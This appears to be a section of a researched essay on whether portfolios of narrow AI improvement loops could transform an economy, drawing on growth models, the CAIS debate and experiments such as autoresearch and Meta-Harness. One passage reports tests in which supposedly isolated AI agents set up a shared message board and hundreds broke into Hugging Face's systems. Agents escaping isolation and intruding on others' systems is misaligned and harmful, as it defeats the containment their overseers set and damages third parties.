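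### How fast automation has to spread

Davidson and colleagues leave weak links out of this calibration, so automated tasks keep their influence however cheap they become. With weak links, a research field with 20 percent of its cost automated today would behave as if it were less automated after each improvement, unless AI also took over new tasks. They find that their result still holds with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

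*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research, assuming a fixed number of human researchers, a fixed stock of chips and many complementary research tasks. In the model, AI progress raises efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing on tasks it can already do. It also raises capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

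Capability sets a ceiling. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, the most research that L human researchers can achieve with unlimited AI help is

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

This is the same ceiling as in the last section, for an economy whose freed workers can move to the remaining tasks. Tadepalli sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, at 0.61. With that value, the ceiling is 5.9 times what the people could do alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90 percent.

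For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double this ceiling. The share of tasks that only people can do must therefore shrink by more than 24 percent per doubling at an elasticity of 0.61, and by more than 38 percent at an elasticity of 0.3. If that share is 40 percent today, it must fall below about 30 percent after one doubling and below 23 percent after two, even at the higher elasticity.

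The same condition applies to efficiency, so each doubling of research effort must more than double the work that existing chips can do. Fast progress in either capability or efficiency can't make up for slow progress in the other. If only capability rises, a fixed amount of computing is spread over more and more tasks, and if only efficiency rises, the tasks that need people slow everything else down.

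In these terms, loops that tune what computers already do raise efficiency, and loops that extend computers to new tasks raise capability. Many firms will find tuning easier, because a process that already runs on a computer usually has records and a metric. A portfolio of mostly tuning loops would not meet Tadepalli's capability condition.

Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent AI progress. A return above 1 passes the test. The estimates are 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress keeps accelerating in 49 percent of simulated draws. The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about the outcome, and Tadepalli calculates that learning it would resolve 45 percent of that uncertainty.

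The estimate for capability provides little evidence about narrow loops. It comes from the time horizons that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures for leading models. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Horizons have doubled every four to seven months because developers have built better general-purpose models. A firm that runs a thousand loops inside fixed permissions may benefit from those models, but its loops didn't improve them.

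Tadepalli's model also covers only the computing that runs automated researchers. The 49 percent figure therefore depends on the assumption that no shortage of computing holds back experiments or the training of new models.

### Accelerations that stay narrow

AI research could speed itself up without doing much for the rest of the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to explain how. In its main feedback loop, better algorithms lead to more capable AI systems, which then find still better algorithms. The AI needs only a limited set of abilities to sustain this loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues call these "narrow capabilities" and those that raise economic output "broad capabilities".

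If better algorithms improve narrow capabilities much more than broad ones, algorithmic progress can accelerate while output hardly changes. The effect of better algorithms on broad capabilities might even weaken over time. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that more training could be enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms but not at other practical work, where good data are scarce. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would probably also reach other work that computers can check easily, including much of mathematics and programming.

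Progress could stall even within AI research. Suppose that training a model requires two algorithms, and AI helps to improve only one of them. The total compute is the sum of what the two algorithms use, so the one that doesn't improve limits overall efficiency. An example using Cunningham and colleagues' formula shows how soon this can matter. In it, the algorithms use the same amount of compute at first, β is 0.5 for the one that AI improves, and each 1 percent gain in overall efficiency speeds up work on that algorithm by 3 percent, which is very strong feedback.

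Overall progress accelerates at first. But as the improving algorithm becomes more efficient, further gains there save less. Once it is 1.7 times as efficient as it was at the start, overall efficiency has risen by only 25 percent and the acceleration has ended. Overall efficiency can't more than double, however long the loop runs. An observer who measured the feedback in the first few months would have seen a self-sustaining acceleration and could easily have forecast an explosion.

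Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts", and they give low limits on improvement as another cause. A kernel is a small program that carries out a calculation on a chip. If it uses the chip at 50 percent of its possible efficiency, no loop can more than double its speed. Other algorithms have much more room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

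They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. It's quick to test whether a kernel runs faster, but slow and expensive to test whether a new model architecture works better at full scale. Loops will therefore tend to concentrate on the algorithm that already improves easily. This makes spurts likely, and a portfolio of loops might consist mostly of spurts, each ending when another part of its process limits progress.

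A system optimized for a narrow benchmark might discover something with wide uses. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of algorithms that learn from very little data and keep learning after a firm deploys them. Such a discovery would quickly broaden progress, but it would do so by making the systems more general, so the resulting growth would no longer come from a portfolio of narrow loops.

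### Measuring the feedback today

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI progress currently sustains its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Their condition multiplies three numbers together, and progress accelerates if the product is greater than 1:

1. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. On their estimates, both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1.
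2. The response of capability to better algorithms is 6.5. In practical terms, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. The response of research to capability is the increase in research productivity from one more point. Cunningham and colleagues know least about this number.

Progress would accelerate if each extra point made research at least 15 percent more productive, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1. One point is the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

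The estimate of the actual gain per point uses the 16-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Evidence from that time doesn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9 percent a point. Reaching 15 percent a point would have taken about a ninefold gain.

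Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 percent a point. An engineer's time is only one input to research, so if experiments still take as long and need as many chips, research speeds up by less than the engineer does.

But an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the return has changed recently. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would be worth about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. This example is hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

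The threshold is also uncertain, because it rests on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and the paper also lists an estimate of tenfold. With tenfold growth and the same research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent, so even 9 percent would exceed it. Research effort may also have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

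The feedback was probably too weak on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, and people outside the laboratories probably cannot tell whether it still is. Tadepalli's result suggests the same, since it also depends on how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Neither calibration measures feedback among ordinary business processes. The evidence is unclear even for AI research, where the product feeds unusually directly into the process that makes it, so a claim of a strong link between complaint handling and stock control would need very good evidence of its own.

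### Data that helps more than one task

Data from one ordinary business process could still help automate another. In *Data-Driven Automation*, machines learn a task from the data firms create by doing it, and some of that data also makes machines better at other tasks. For example, records of how staff write emails might help a model write advertising copy, but probably wouldn't help it prove theorems.

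With the stock of capital held fixed, the simulations mostly show level transfer, although the mechanism looks like rate transfer because more productive tasks generate more data, which then improve other tasks. When tasks are complements, letting data help a wider range of tasks makes little difference, because capital already flows to the tasks with little data. Making each piece of shared data more useful gives automation a one-time boost, after which it continues at about its old pace.

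That pace is slow because data have diminishing returns. In the paper's numerical examples, doubling the data for a task makes machines only about 15 percent more productive at it. With those returns, the share of tasks that people perform halves in the long run only each time the elapsed time grows 16-fold. If people still did 10 percent of tasks after ten years, they would do 5 percent after 160 years.

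Data transfer matters more when tasks are very easy to substitute for one another. Without it, capital can concentrate in the few tasks with the most data, leaving the rest unautomated. A network of transfers that eventually connects every task prevents this and leads to full automation in the long run. But in the numerical examples, capital concentrates this way only when the elasticity of substitution is above 5, far from the values below 1 in the last section's evidence.

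The paper also considers an economy with a "core" of tasks, such as software, that share data strongly with each other and only weakly with other tasks. Stronger sharing inside the core can delay automation elsewhere, because the more productive core attracts capital. According to the paper's formula, this happens only if core and outside tasks are good substitutes. If they are complements, a more productive core makes it worthwhile to automate the outside tasks sooner.

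*Data-Driven Automation* adds saving and investment to the model and removes the transfer of data between tasks, and output still becomes infinite at a finite date. Data alone or capital alone would produce only finite growth, but together they reinforce each other. More machines produce more output, which generates more data. That data improves the machines, which makes further investment worthwhile.

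This is the most favourable result for narrow loops in any of these models, because each task learns only from its own data. It shows that growth can explode without know-how passing between processes. But it rests on a strong assumption that machines can become unlimitedly productive at every task if they get enough data, so no task permanently holds back growth. The proof also treats all tasks as alike, and the argument would fail if a task produced no useful data or if customers wanted a person to perform it. The result doesn't give the date of the explosion, which would be finite but could be very distant.

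Reinvestment may take effect sooner inside individual firms. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "output" in such models can mean the revenue of a single AI company, which buys more chips and data as its products improve. They think this is already happening, although outside investors still provide most of the money. They expect the cycle to be slower across a whole economy. A single company can buy more chips without changing their price much, but an economy has to build the factories, power stations and data centres. They note that local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

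## Whether a coordinated set of narrow systems is still narrow

Growth models rarely distinguish a thousand specialised machines from one versatile machine that does a thousand jobs. The difference matters for the claim that loops could transform an economy without any of them becoming general. "General" can describe the task a loop works on, the model that proposes changes inside the loop, or the whole set of loops.

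The retailer's complaints loop has a narrow task, but its proposer is a general-purpose language model that the retailer could also use, unchanged, to propose warehouse routes or draft a lease. A portfolio of loops is general if together they can take on nearly any process, including ones nobody had in mind when the first loops started. Similarly, each surgeon in a hospital has a broad education and performs only a few kinds of operation, while the hospital as a whole can treat almost any illness.

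These loops already have a general part, the language model that proposes changes, and its generality has large effects. It makes new loops cheap to add. An older program for tuning delivery routes couldn't edit a support agent's instructions, so a firm that wanted to automate both tasks had to build or buy a separate program for each. With a language model, the firm needs a new metric and new permissions, but not a new proposer. Progress outside the portfolio can also speed up the loops, because a better version of the model from its developer can improve the proposals in all of them at once.

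The automation loops of 2026 are narrow uses of a general model. However well they do, they can show at most that such uses are enough to transform an economy, not that narrow AI is enough.

### Services that build services

Before language models were good at many tasks, Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a collection of narrow systems could do everything people expect of an artificial general intelligence (AGI). He called the collection Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Each service performs a bounded task. His example is a system that translates text. It might translate better if it knew a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but translation would still be its only task.

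The collection becomes general because one of its services is developing new services. Drexler reasons that AI will gradually automate all human tasks, including the work of building AI systems, which will therefore speed up. He divides this work into jobs such as interpreting a request, suggesting a design, building and testing the system, and upgrading it after use. Suppose the retailer wants to forecast umbrella sales and has no system for it. The development services turn the request into a design, build a forecaster and test it. The forecaster can only predict umbrella sales, but the collection has gained a new ability and can repeat the procedure for the next request.

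No single service needs every ability, but to meet open-ended demand, the collection needs a general ability to add new services. Drexler therefore writes that the C in CAIS ("comprehensive") is effectively equivalent to the G in AGI ("general"). In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 EA Global talk on the same ideas, he explained that he chose another word because people who hear "AGI" think of a single agent, while he regards agents as one kind of product among many.

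Drexler therefore doesn't support the view that a portfolio of narrow systems can match general intelligence and stay narrow. He thinks the whole would be general, but that no single agent would have to contain all of that generality. He also conceded in 2019 that people still had to define what an automated search could look for, and he expected this to continue for some time. Firms that run automation loops are in much the same position, since someone has to choose the metric.

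### Whether one integrated system would win

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Comments on CAIS*, objects that many complex tasks don't split into separable parts. To write his critique, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on wide background knowledge. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He accepts that a capable AI might have modules inside it, but argues that modules shaped freely by training will outcompete modules with jobs people can specify, because we don't know how best to divide a system internally.

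Ngo adds that people reuse the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it is probably more efficient to build them once, in a single system that can also learn new tasks quickly. Some person or system also has to oversee the services, and combining them for an arbitrary new task requires a broad understanding of the world. The generality that Drexler spread across the services might therefore end up in the overseer instead.

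Drexler replies that an integrated agent must do this work too, because whatever lets an AGI learn a new trade or combine two skills must do the same job as a set of services with a way of coordinating them. Calling the system one agent obscures these mechanisms but doesn't simplify them. He also expects optimisation to make systems narrower, because a system pushed to do one task well with few resources has none to spare for anything else.

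This answers the objection that services couldn't be general, but it doesn't show that they would be cheaper or better. Ngo's view has held up better on shared faculties, since firms build their loops on a few general models instead of training a separate proposer for each process. Drexler's has held up better on deployment, because firms give those models bounded jobs with limited permissions. In a later comment, included in the Astral Codex Ten post *Open Thread 208*, Ngo says he still expects unified systems without modules.

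Ngo nevertheless finds it plausible, as Drexler argues, that AI services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single superhuman AGI exists, and this is the part of Drexler's case that matters most for the economy. For example, an AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as people do. If the same happened across the professions, society could change greatly while each system stayed limited.

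### Spread out or concentrated

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated a related question on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Hanson argued that capability comes mostly from many modest improvements that different groups find and then sell, share or copy. He thought an AI project would depend on the rest of the economy for most of what it knew, so it couldn't get far ahead alone. He pointed out that farming and industry each greatly sped up economic growth without letting one small group of inventors take over the world.

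Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could matter more than many specific ones. Evolution turned an ape's brain into a human one with fairly small changes, which gave humans abilities that no other animal has. He argued that an AI able to improve its own design might make a comparable jump within one project.

The disagreement is partly about how "lumpy" progress is, meaning whether it arrives in a few large pieces or many small ones. Hanson returned to this question in a 2019 post, "How lumpy AI services?", which the online reference page *Comprehensive AI Services* lists as further reading on Drexler's model.

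Spread-out progress can be fast. Hanson himself thought that machine intelligence might one day make the world economy double within weeks or months. His picture fits a portfolio of loops fairly well, since firms find small gains in many places and copy one another. But it fits the proposers badly, because a handful of laboratories train these models, and each new one is a large advance that can reach thousands of loops at once. Loops therefore combine the spread-out use Hanson described with a concentrated source of improvement, although several laboratories compete to supply it.

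### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) updates the idea of services to cover AI agents that can find and hire each other. Its "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general.

They illustrate it with a financial report. Agent A plans the work and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and A writes the summary. The group can produce a report that no member could produce alone, which is a real gain in ability. But a financial report is still one kind of task, and a single 2026 model with the right tools could probably do all four jobs. The example shows that agents can combine their skills, but not that the combination amounts to general intelligence.

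The agents exchange tasks, data, finished pieces of work and access to tools. In a market, they could also pay each other for skills they lack. These exchanges don't necessarily make an agent better at its own job. When C sends D a table of figures, D can complete an analysis it couldn't have started without them, but the figures won't improve its next analysis. Delegation lets a network do more kinds of work, which may raise coverage, but it doesn't make any process improve faster.

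How far delegation spreads depends on how hard it is to connect the agents. Connecting every pair of 100 agents separately takes 4,950 connections, but if all the agents follow one standard, each needs only one adapter. This is why Tomašev and colleagues think protocols such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent may matter as much as the agents' skills.

Transaction costs affect loops in the same way. Suppose a loop that handles product returns would save the retailer $2,000 a year. The loop would pay for itself in five years if connecting it to the firm's systems cost $10,000, and in three months if connecting it cost $500. A fall in connection costs can make many small processes worth automating even if no model improves. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse while these costs are high, and to grow very quickly if standards bring them close to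 zero. They also note that new technologies have often lowered measured productivity at first, while firms paid to reorganise.

The case for the hypothesis is mostly economic. Frontier models cost too much for most tasks, so firms buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and the number of specialised models grows. Tomašev and colleagues offer no experiment in which a network of limited agents reached general ability. They suggest that such a network would routinely solve problems that no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. The shift to general ability might be gradual, or it might be sudden when somebody introduces a better orchestrator, the program that assigns tasks to agents.

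*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also discusses large collectives of agents, as one of four routes from human-level AGI to superintelligence. That route starts from AGI, so it lends little support to the idea that narrow systems could reach superintelligence.

### Mosaic intelligence and its limit

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model mathematically how well agents combine. Each worker, human or AI, has task skills and a separate skill at coordinating with others. Workers join competing firms. The supply of people is fixed, but firms can run any number of copies of one type of AI at a constant cost per copy.

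In the paper's worked example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores on the two tasks, which a low score pulls down sharply. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on both tasks, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this gain from complementary skills "mosaic intelligence". Six-person firms produce 13.8 units per worker with a balanced mix and 5.0 with coders alone.

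An AI can therefore match or beat the average person on every individual test without displacing teams of people. When Imas and colleagues add such an AI to the example, all fourteen people keep their jobs, but the pay of coders and writers falls from 4.15 to 2.90.

The model has only one type of AI, and copies share the same weaknesses, so only people have the mosaic advantage here. It's less clear whether a portfolio of loops could have one. Tomašev and colleagues argue that agents become specialists through the tools and control programs developers build around them. If that specialisation goes deep enough, the calculation for coders and writers would also apply to loops.

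The same arithmetic also makes Ngo's objection precise. An integrated system that scored 6 on both skills would beat the mixed team's 5, assuming equal cost and coordination, even though each specialist is better at its own job. This happens because the formula averages everyone's skills, as if coders also had to write. Imas and colleagues give another version in which firms assign each worker to the tasks that suit it best, and there the mixed team produces as much per worker as an integrated system that scores 9 on both. So specialists' weaker skills can reduce output a lot, but only when the work doesn't divide cleanly among them.

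Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully grow. In the example,

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y−1)

where L is competence, m is the number of workers and y is their average coordination skill. The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the cost of coordinating more people, and it keeps rising as long as y is below 1. Output per worker peaks when the firm has 1.75/(1−y) − 1 members. That is 6 workers when y is 0.75 and 174 when y is 0.99. Above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, and Imas and colleagues find that a single giant AI firm ends up supplying almost all of a very large market. Better task skills raise output but leave the best size unchanged.

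Crossing that threshold changes an industry's structure more than its productivity, at least at first. By the formula, raising y from 0.75 to just under 1 makes each worker at most 2.1 times as productive. At a y of 1.05, once the benefits of dividing work have levelled off, a firm must grow about a million times larger to double its output per worker.

The model also has no research or saving, so it does not directly predict growth. We can add a simple form of reinvestment by letting firms spend a fixed share of output on more AI copies at a constant price. With y at 1.05, the ε in the growth equation is then about 0.05, and output would become infinite after about a century even if growth began at 20 percent a year.

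Current AI teams seem to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Toby Ord that correspond to a y between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents produce only three to five times as much. The estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner, a main reason for using many agents. Imas and colleagues also cite experiments in which adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39 to 70 percent. Tomašev and colleagues expect digital agents to coordinate better than people because they can exchange data quickly and may be copies of one model. They may be right, but these results suggest otherwise.

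The estimates concern agents working on the same problem. Loops that handle complaints and plan warehouse routes can run independently and avoid most coordination overhead, so ten of them may well yield ten times the gain of one. They only need to coordinate when a change in one process affects another, or when the firm wants to apply what it learned from one process to another.

### Who starts the next loop

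A portfolio of isolated loops is as narrow as its parts. It covers only the processes someone set it up to cover, and its gains add up as they do in the models without transfer. Isolation takes some effort to maintain. Imas and colleagues describe tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents found a shared store of software packages and improvised a message board, and about 700 agents then broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Those agents were far more capable and less restricted than a loop that edits a pricing rule, but loops in one firm may also share storage.

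In most firms, people will probably connect the loops. A manager might notice that the order check from the complaints loop would help with returns, choose stock forecasting as the next process to automate, and argue with colleagues about the metric. The firm as a whole can handle almost any process, but it could do that before it had loops, because the generality comes from its staff. Their attention limits how many loops the firm can start and how quickly a useful trick spreads. More computing power doesn't remove that limit, so the managers become a weak link of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe.

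A system could take over the work of choosing and managing the loops. It would search the firm's costs for a promising process, write a metric for it, divide computing between loops, start a new loop and close those that had stopped improving. Drexler's development services, Ngo's overseer and the orchestrator in a patchwork AGI all have roughly this job. If such a system could do this for nearly any process, the portfolio would be general even though each loop was still limited to its own domain. A resulting economic transformation would be evidence for Drexler's kind of general intelligence, so it wouldn't show that an economy can be transformed without general intelligence.

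Having people in the process doesn't show which case a firm is in. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives and hired people only for specialised or physical jobs. A retailer where software decides which loops to run and staff label difficult complaints is closer to such a network than to a firm where managers choose the loops and software does the labelling.

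## Experiments on single loops

A portfolio's gains come from individual processes, whether managers or software choose the loops. Training a small language model has more public results than any other process, because anyone with a suitable machine could run Karpathy's autoresearch.

### Seven hundred five-minute runs

Autoresearch has three files. The first prepares the training data and computes the score, and the agent can't change it. The second contains a person's instructions. The third contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may rewrite any part of it. Each experiment trains a model for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). The score is the validation loss, the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't trained on, so lower is better.

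Karpathy left the agent running for two days, and it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to Kahn's article for Fortune (2026). That is one improvement per 35 experiments. Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model and measured an 11 percent cut in its training time.

The leaderboard for nanochat, Karpathy's code for training small models, tracks how long eight GPUs need to train a model that matches GPT-2 on a broad test called CORE. The record stood at 2.02 hours on 4 March, so an 11 percent cut would bring it to about 1.8 hours. Two people had set that record by switching to a different training dataset, which cut the time by 27 percent from the previous record of 2.76 hours. That one human decision saved more than twice as much, in percentage terms, as the agent's 20 changes combined. The agent couldn't have made the same decision in the published version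 of autoresearch, because it isn't allowed to change the file that prepares the data.

Several people have repeated the experiment. Belio (2026), in *Autonomous ML research loop with Red Hat OpenShift AI*, ran it for 24 hours on Red Hat's platform. SkyPilot, which makes a tool for running jobs on cloud computers, gave the agent 16 GPUs for eight hours, which cost under $300. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, posted his results from a company model. Garry's List, a website that reproduces Karpathy's launch announcement, has the counts for two of his early runs.

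| Run | Who measured it | Experiments | Changes kept | Success rate | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify model | Lütke | 37 | not given | – | 19% better performance |
| Early autoresearch run | Karpathy | 83 | 15 | 18% | not given |
| Red Hat | Belio | 198 | 29 | 15% | 2.3% lower loss |
| Another early run | Karpathy | 276 | 29 | 11% | not given |
| Two-day run | Karpathy | 700 | 20 | 2.9% | 11% less training time |
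| 16 GPUs | SkyPilot | 910 | not given | – | 2.87% lower loss |

The gains are in different units, so Shopify's 19 percent doesn't mean its loop worked better than the others. The success rate is lower in the longer runs, but this is only weak evidence of diminishing returns, because the runs started from different code and Karpathy may have counted successes more strictly in the two-day run.

The three measured falls in validation loss are surprisingly close. Two are in the table, and the third comes from a log described in adlrocha's *Auto-research*, in which a 10.5-hour run on one GPU lowered the loss by 2.82 percent. At about ten to twelve experiments an hour, that run included between 100 and 130 experiments. SkyPilot's agent ran at least seven times as many and lowered the loss by nearly the same amount.

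### Gain by number of trials

SkyPilot also published its results by phase, and these give the best available curve for a single loop. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of experiments.

| Experiments | What the agent changed | Fall in loss | Fall per 100 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | Basic settings, such as batch size | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 200–420 | Width of the model | 0.004 | 0.0018 |
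| 420–560 | Settings for the wider model | 0.002 | 0.0014 |
| 560–700 | The optimizer | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| 700–910 | Combinations of the final settings | under 0.0001 | under 0.00005 |

The first 200 experiments produced about three quarters of the total gain. The last 210 produced almost nothing.

Even this curve probably overstates the gains in the later phases. Three of the 16 GPUs were a faster type, and the same settings scored about 0.005 better on them because a faster chip fits more training into five minutes. The gains after experiment 420 total 0.003, less than that difference. If the starting score came from a slower chip and the final score from a faster one, the true improvement was closer to 2.4 percent than 2.87 percent. SkyPilot also claims that widening the model helped more than all the optimizer tuning combined, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures for the first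 two phases.

Parallel running mostly saved time. SkyPilot estimates that one GPU would have needed about 72 hours to reach the same result, so 16 GPUs were nine times faster and used almost twice as much computing. (The 72 hours come from a simulation.)

A loop can do much better on code that nobody has tuned for speed. Lütke also used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, which Shopify has used since 2005 to turn templates into web pages. Willison, a programmer and blogger, cites Lütke's own submission as saying that dozens of small optimizations made Liquid 53 percent faster at its main task.

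### Loops that rewrite an agent

In the experiments closest to the retailer's complaints loop, a loop rewrites an agent's *harness*, the code around a language model that determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and what the system stores.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) automated this work without changing the model inside the harness. In each round, the proposer, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, writes one or more new harnesses, and a program scores them on a set of search tasks. The code, the scores and a full record of what each harness did are saved in a folder. The agent can open any of these files before its next proposal, and in the most demanding experiment it read a median of 82 per round. A single evaluation can generate 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of feedback, while earlier methods gave the proposer at most about 30,000 per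 step.

The clearest test was text classification. A model had to predict criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the ingredients of a chemical reaction from its product. The agent proposed 40 harnesses. Lee and colleagues picked one by its score on the search tasks and ran it on held-out cases, which the loop had never used. With this harness, the model got 48.6 percent right on average, compared with 40.9 percent with ACE, the best hand-designed harness, and 40.8 percent when it was simply shown all the available examples.

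Most of that gain came from the criminal charges dataset, where accuracy rose from ACE's 29 percent to 45 percent. Accuracy on diseases rose from 78 to 87 percent, but on chemistry it fell from 16 to 14 percent.

The gains were smaller where people had already worked hard on the problem. For olympiad mathematics, the loop designed a method for looking up similar solved problems. With the model used during the loop's search, this method raised accuracy from 47.6 percent without any lookup to 50.6 percent, but a standard keyword search already reached 48.9 percent. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long computing tasks on which many teams compete, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 76.4 percent with the new harness and 74.7 percent with the hand-built harness the loop started from, a difference of about one and a half tasks. Another team's entry scored 81.8 percent.

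In the log of the TerminalBench-2 search, the first six rounds all scored below the starting harness. In two of them, the proposer had added instructions to clean up at the end of a task, and the agent running the tasks then deleted files it still needed. The best change of the run came in the seventh round, when the proposer left the existing code alone and added a short description of the computer (its files, languages and installed tools) to the opening prompt.

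Some companies claim much larger successes. ThirdLayer says that agents improved by a similar loop took top places on leaderboards, and CLS (2026) announced on X that one internal system at Recursive_SI had set records on three AI research benchmarks. These are the companies' own claims and should be treated as unverified.

### Better models or longer runs

Anthropic has given successive models the same kind of task, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model. By its own measurements, the speed-up was about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026.

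The two results come from different models, so the figures alone don't show how much of the 17-fold rise in under a year came from better models and how much from longer looping. The rise therefore isn't clear evidence against a flattening curve. To separate the two causes, Anthropic would have to give the older model as many attempts as the newer one, and the newer model as few as the older.

SkyPilot's curve suggests that running the loop for longer explains little of it. Going from 200 experiments to 910 increased the total gain by about a third. If Anthropic's task behaved the same way on a logarithmic scale, 4.5 times as many attempts would have turned a 3-fold speed-up into a 4-fold one.

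Lee and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving several search methods the same proposer model and the same number of evaluations on the text-classification task. In one control, the model made independent proposals without seeing earlier results, so there was no loop. Its best proposal scored 44.2 percent on the search tasks. Three established search methods, which feed results back, reached 40.2, 43.3 and 45.6 percent. Only Meta-Harness was far ahead, at 56.7 percent. When Lee and colleagues restricted its proposer to the code and scores of earlier attempts, without the full records, its best result fell to 41.3 percent.

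Repetition by itself added almost nothing in this experiment. The gain came from a model that could process long records of failure and identify the causes. Lee and colleagues think this became practical only when coding agents improved around early 2026. Most of the rise in Anthropic's figures therefore probably comes from better general models, although one classification task and one training script are weak evidence for that.

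If this is right, a firm whose loop has stopped finding improvements should expect to gain more from the next model release than from another thousand trials.

The 52-fold figure also depends on how slow the original code was. In a July note on measuring AI research, METR (2026) warns that agents may find good solutions to textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimized algorithms that leading laboratories use. Most such benchmarks have no human baseline, or have one based on only 8 or 40 hours of work.

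### Why the curve flattens

Sometimes the measure itself limits how much a loop can improve. The retailer's agent can improve by at most 37 percent from 365 matches, because there are only 500 recorded answers to match. If employees got 20 of those answers wrong, an agent that handled every complaint correctly would score 480. Validation loss has a floor too, because no model can predict text perfectly. Cunningham and colleagues' chip program was also limited, since it could at most double its speed.

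More often, the proposer seems to run out of easy changes while plenty of room for improvement remains. These two causes look the same on a graph, but giving the proposer new ideas can show which one applies. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to take inspiration from a related project. Training time fell from 1.8 hours to 1.65, another 8 percent, partly through changes to the model's architecture, so training had not been close to a physical limit after the first round.

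SkyPilot found something similar in a later loop that sped up llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. The agent read papers and studied competing programs before it wrote any code. It ran roughly 30 experiments for about $29, and five of them worked. SkyPilot reports that agents working from the code alone missed some of these improvements.

The longest record of progress on a single narrow process comes from people. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss as fast as possible. METR (2026) classified all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, during which the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques for 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun for 1.6. (The factors multiply.)

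One process with one metric became 31 times faster in under two years, and METR attributes a factor of about 21 to shallow or moderately difficult ideas, the kind agents can already supply. But most of the speed-up relied on knowledge produced elsewhere. If thousands of firms ran loops on their own processes and kept the findings private, their agents would have less new knowledge to borrow, and the gains would level off sooner.

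Agents have contributed little to the speedrun so far. By April 2026 they shared credit for four of the 77 records. None of the four came from a deep idea, though one agent discovered that the code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR points out that recent human records are similar in this respect, so four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the AI company Intology, gave a less favourable result. According to a summary by Backlist, a site that ranks posts about AI, coding agents mostly tuned settings and recovered only 9.3 percent of the human progress. Intology builds its own research agent, which is a reason to wait for an independent test.

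A loop can also keep raising its score after the process has stopped improving, even if the metric measures the right thing, because scores vary by chance. Suppose the unchanged support agent answers slightly differently each time, so its score typically moves by five answers in either direction. If a loop tries 100 changes that have no effect, the best of them will score about 12 answers above the average. The retailer's first kept change raised the score from 355 to 365, which could have been luck.

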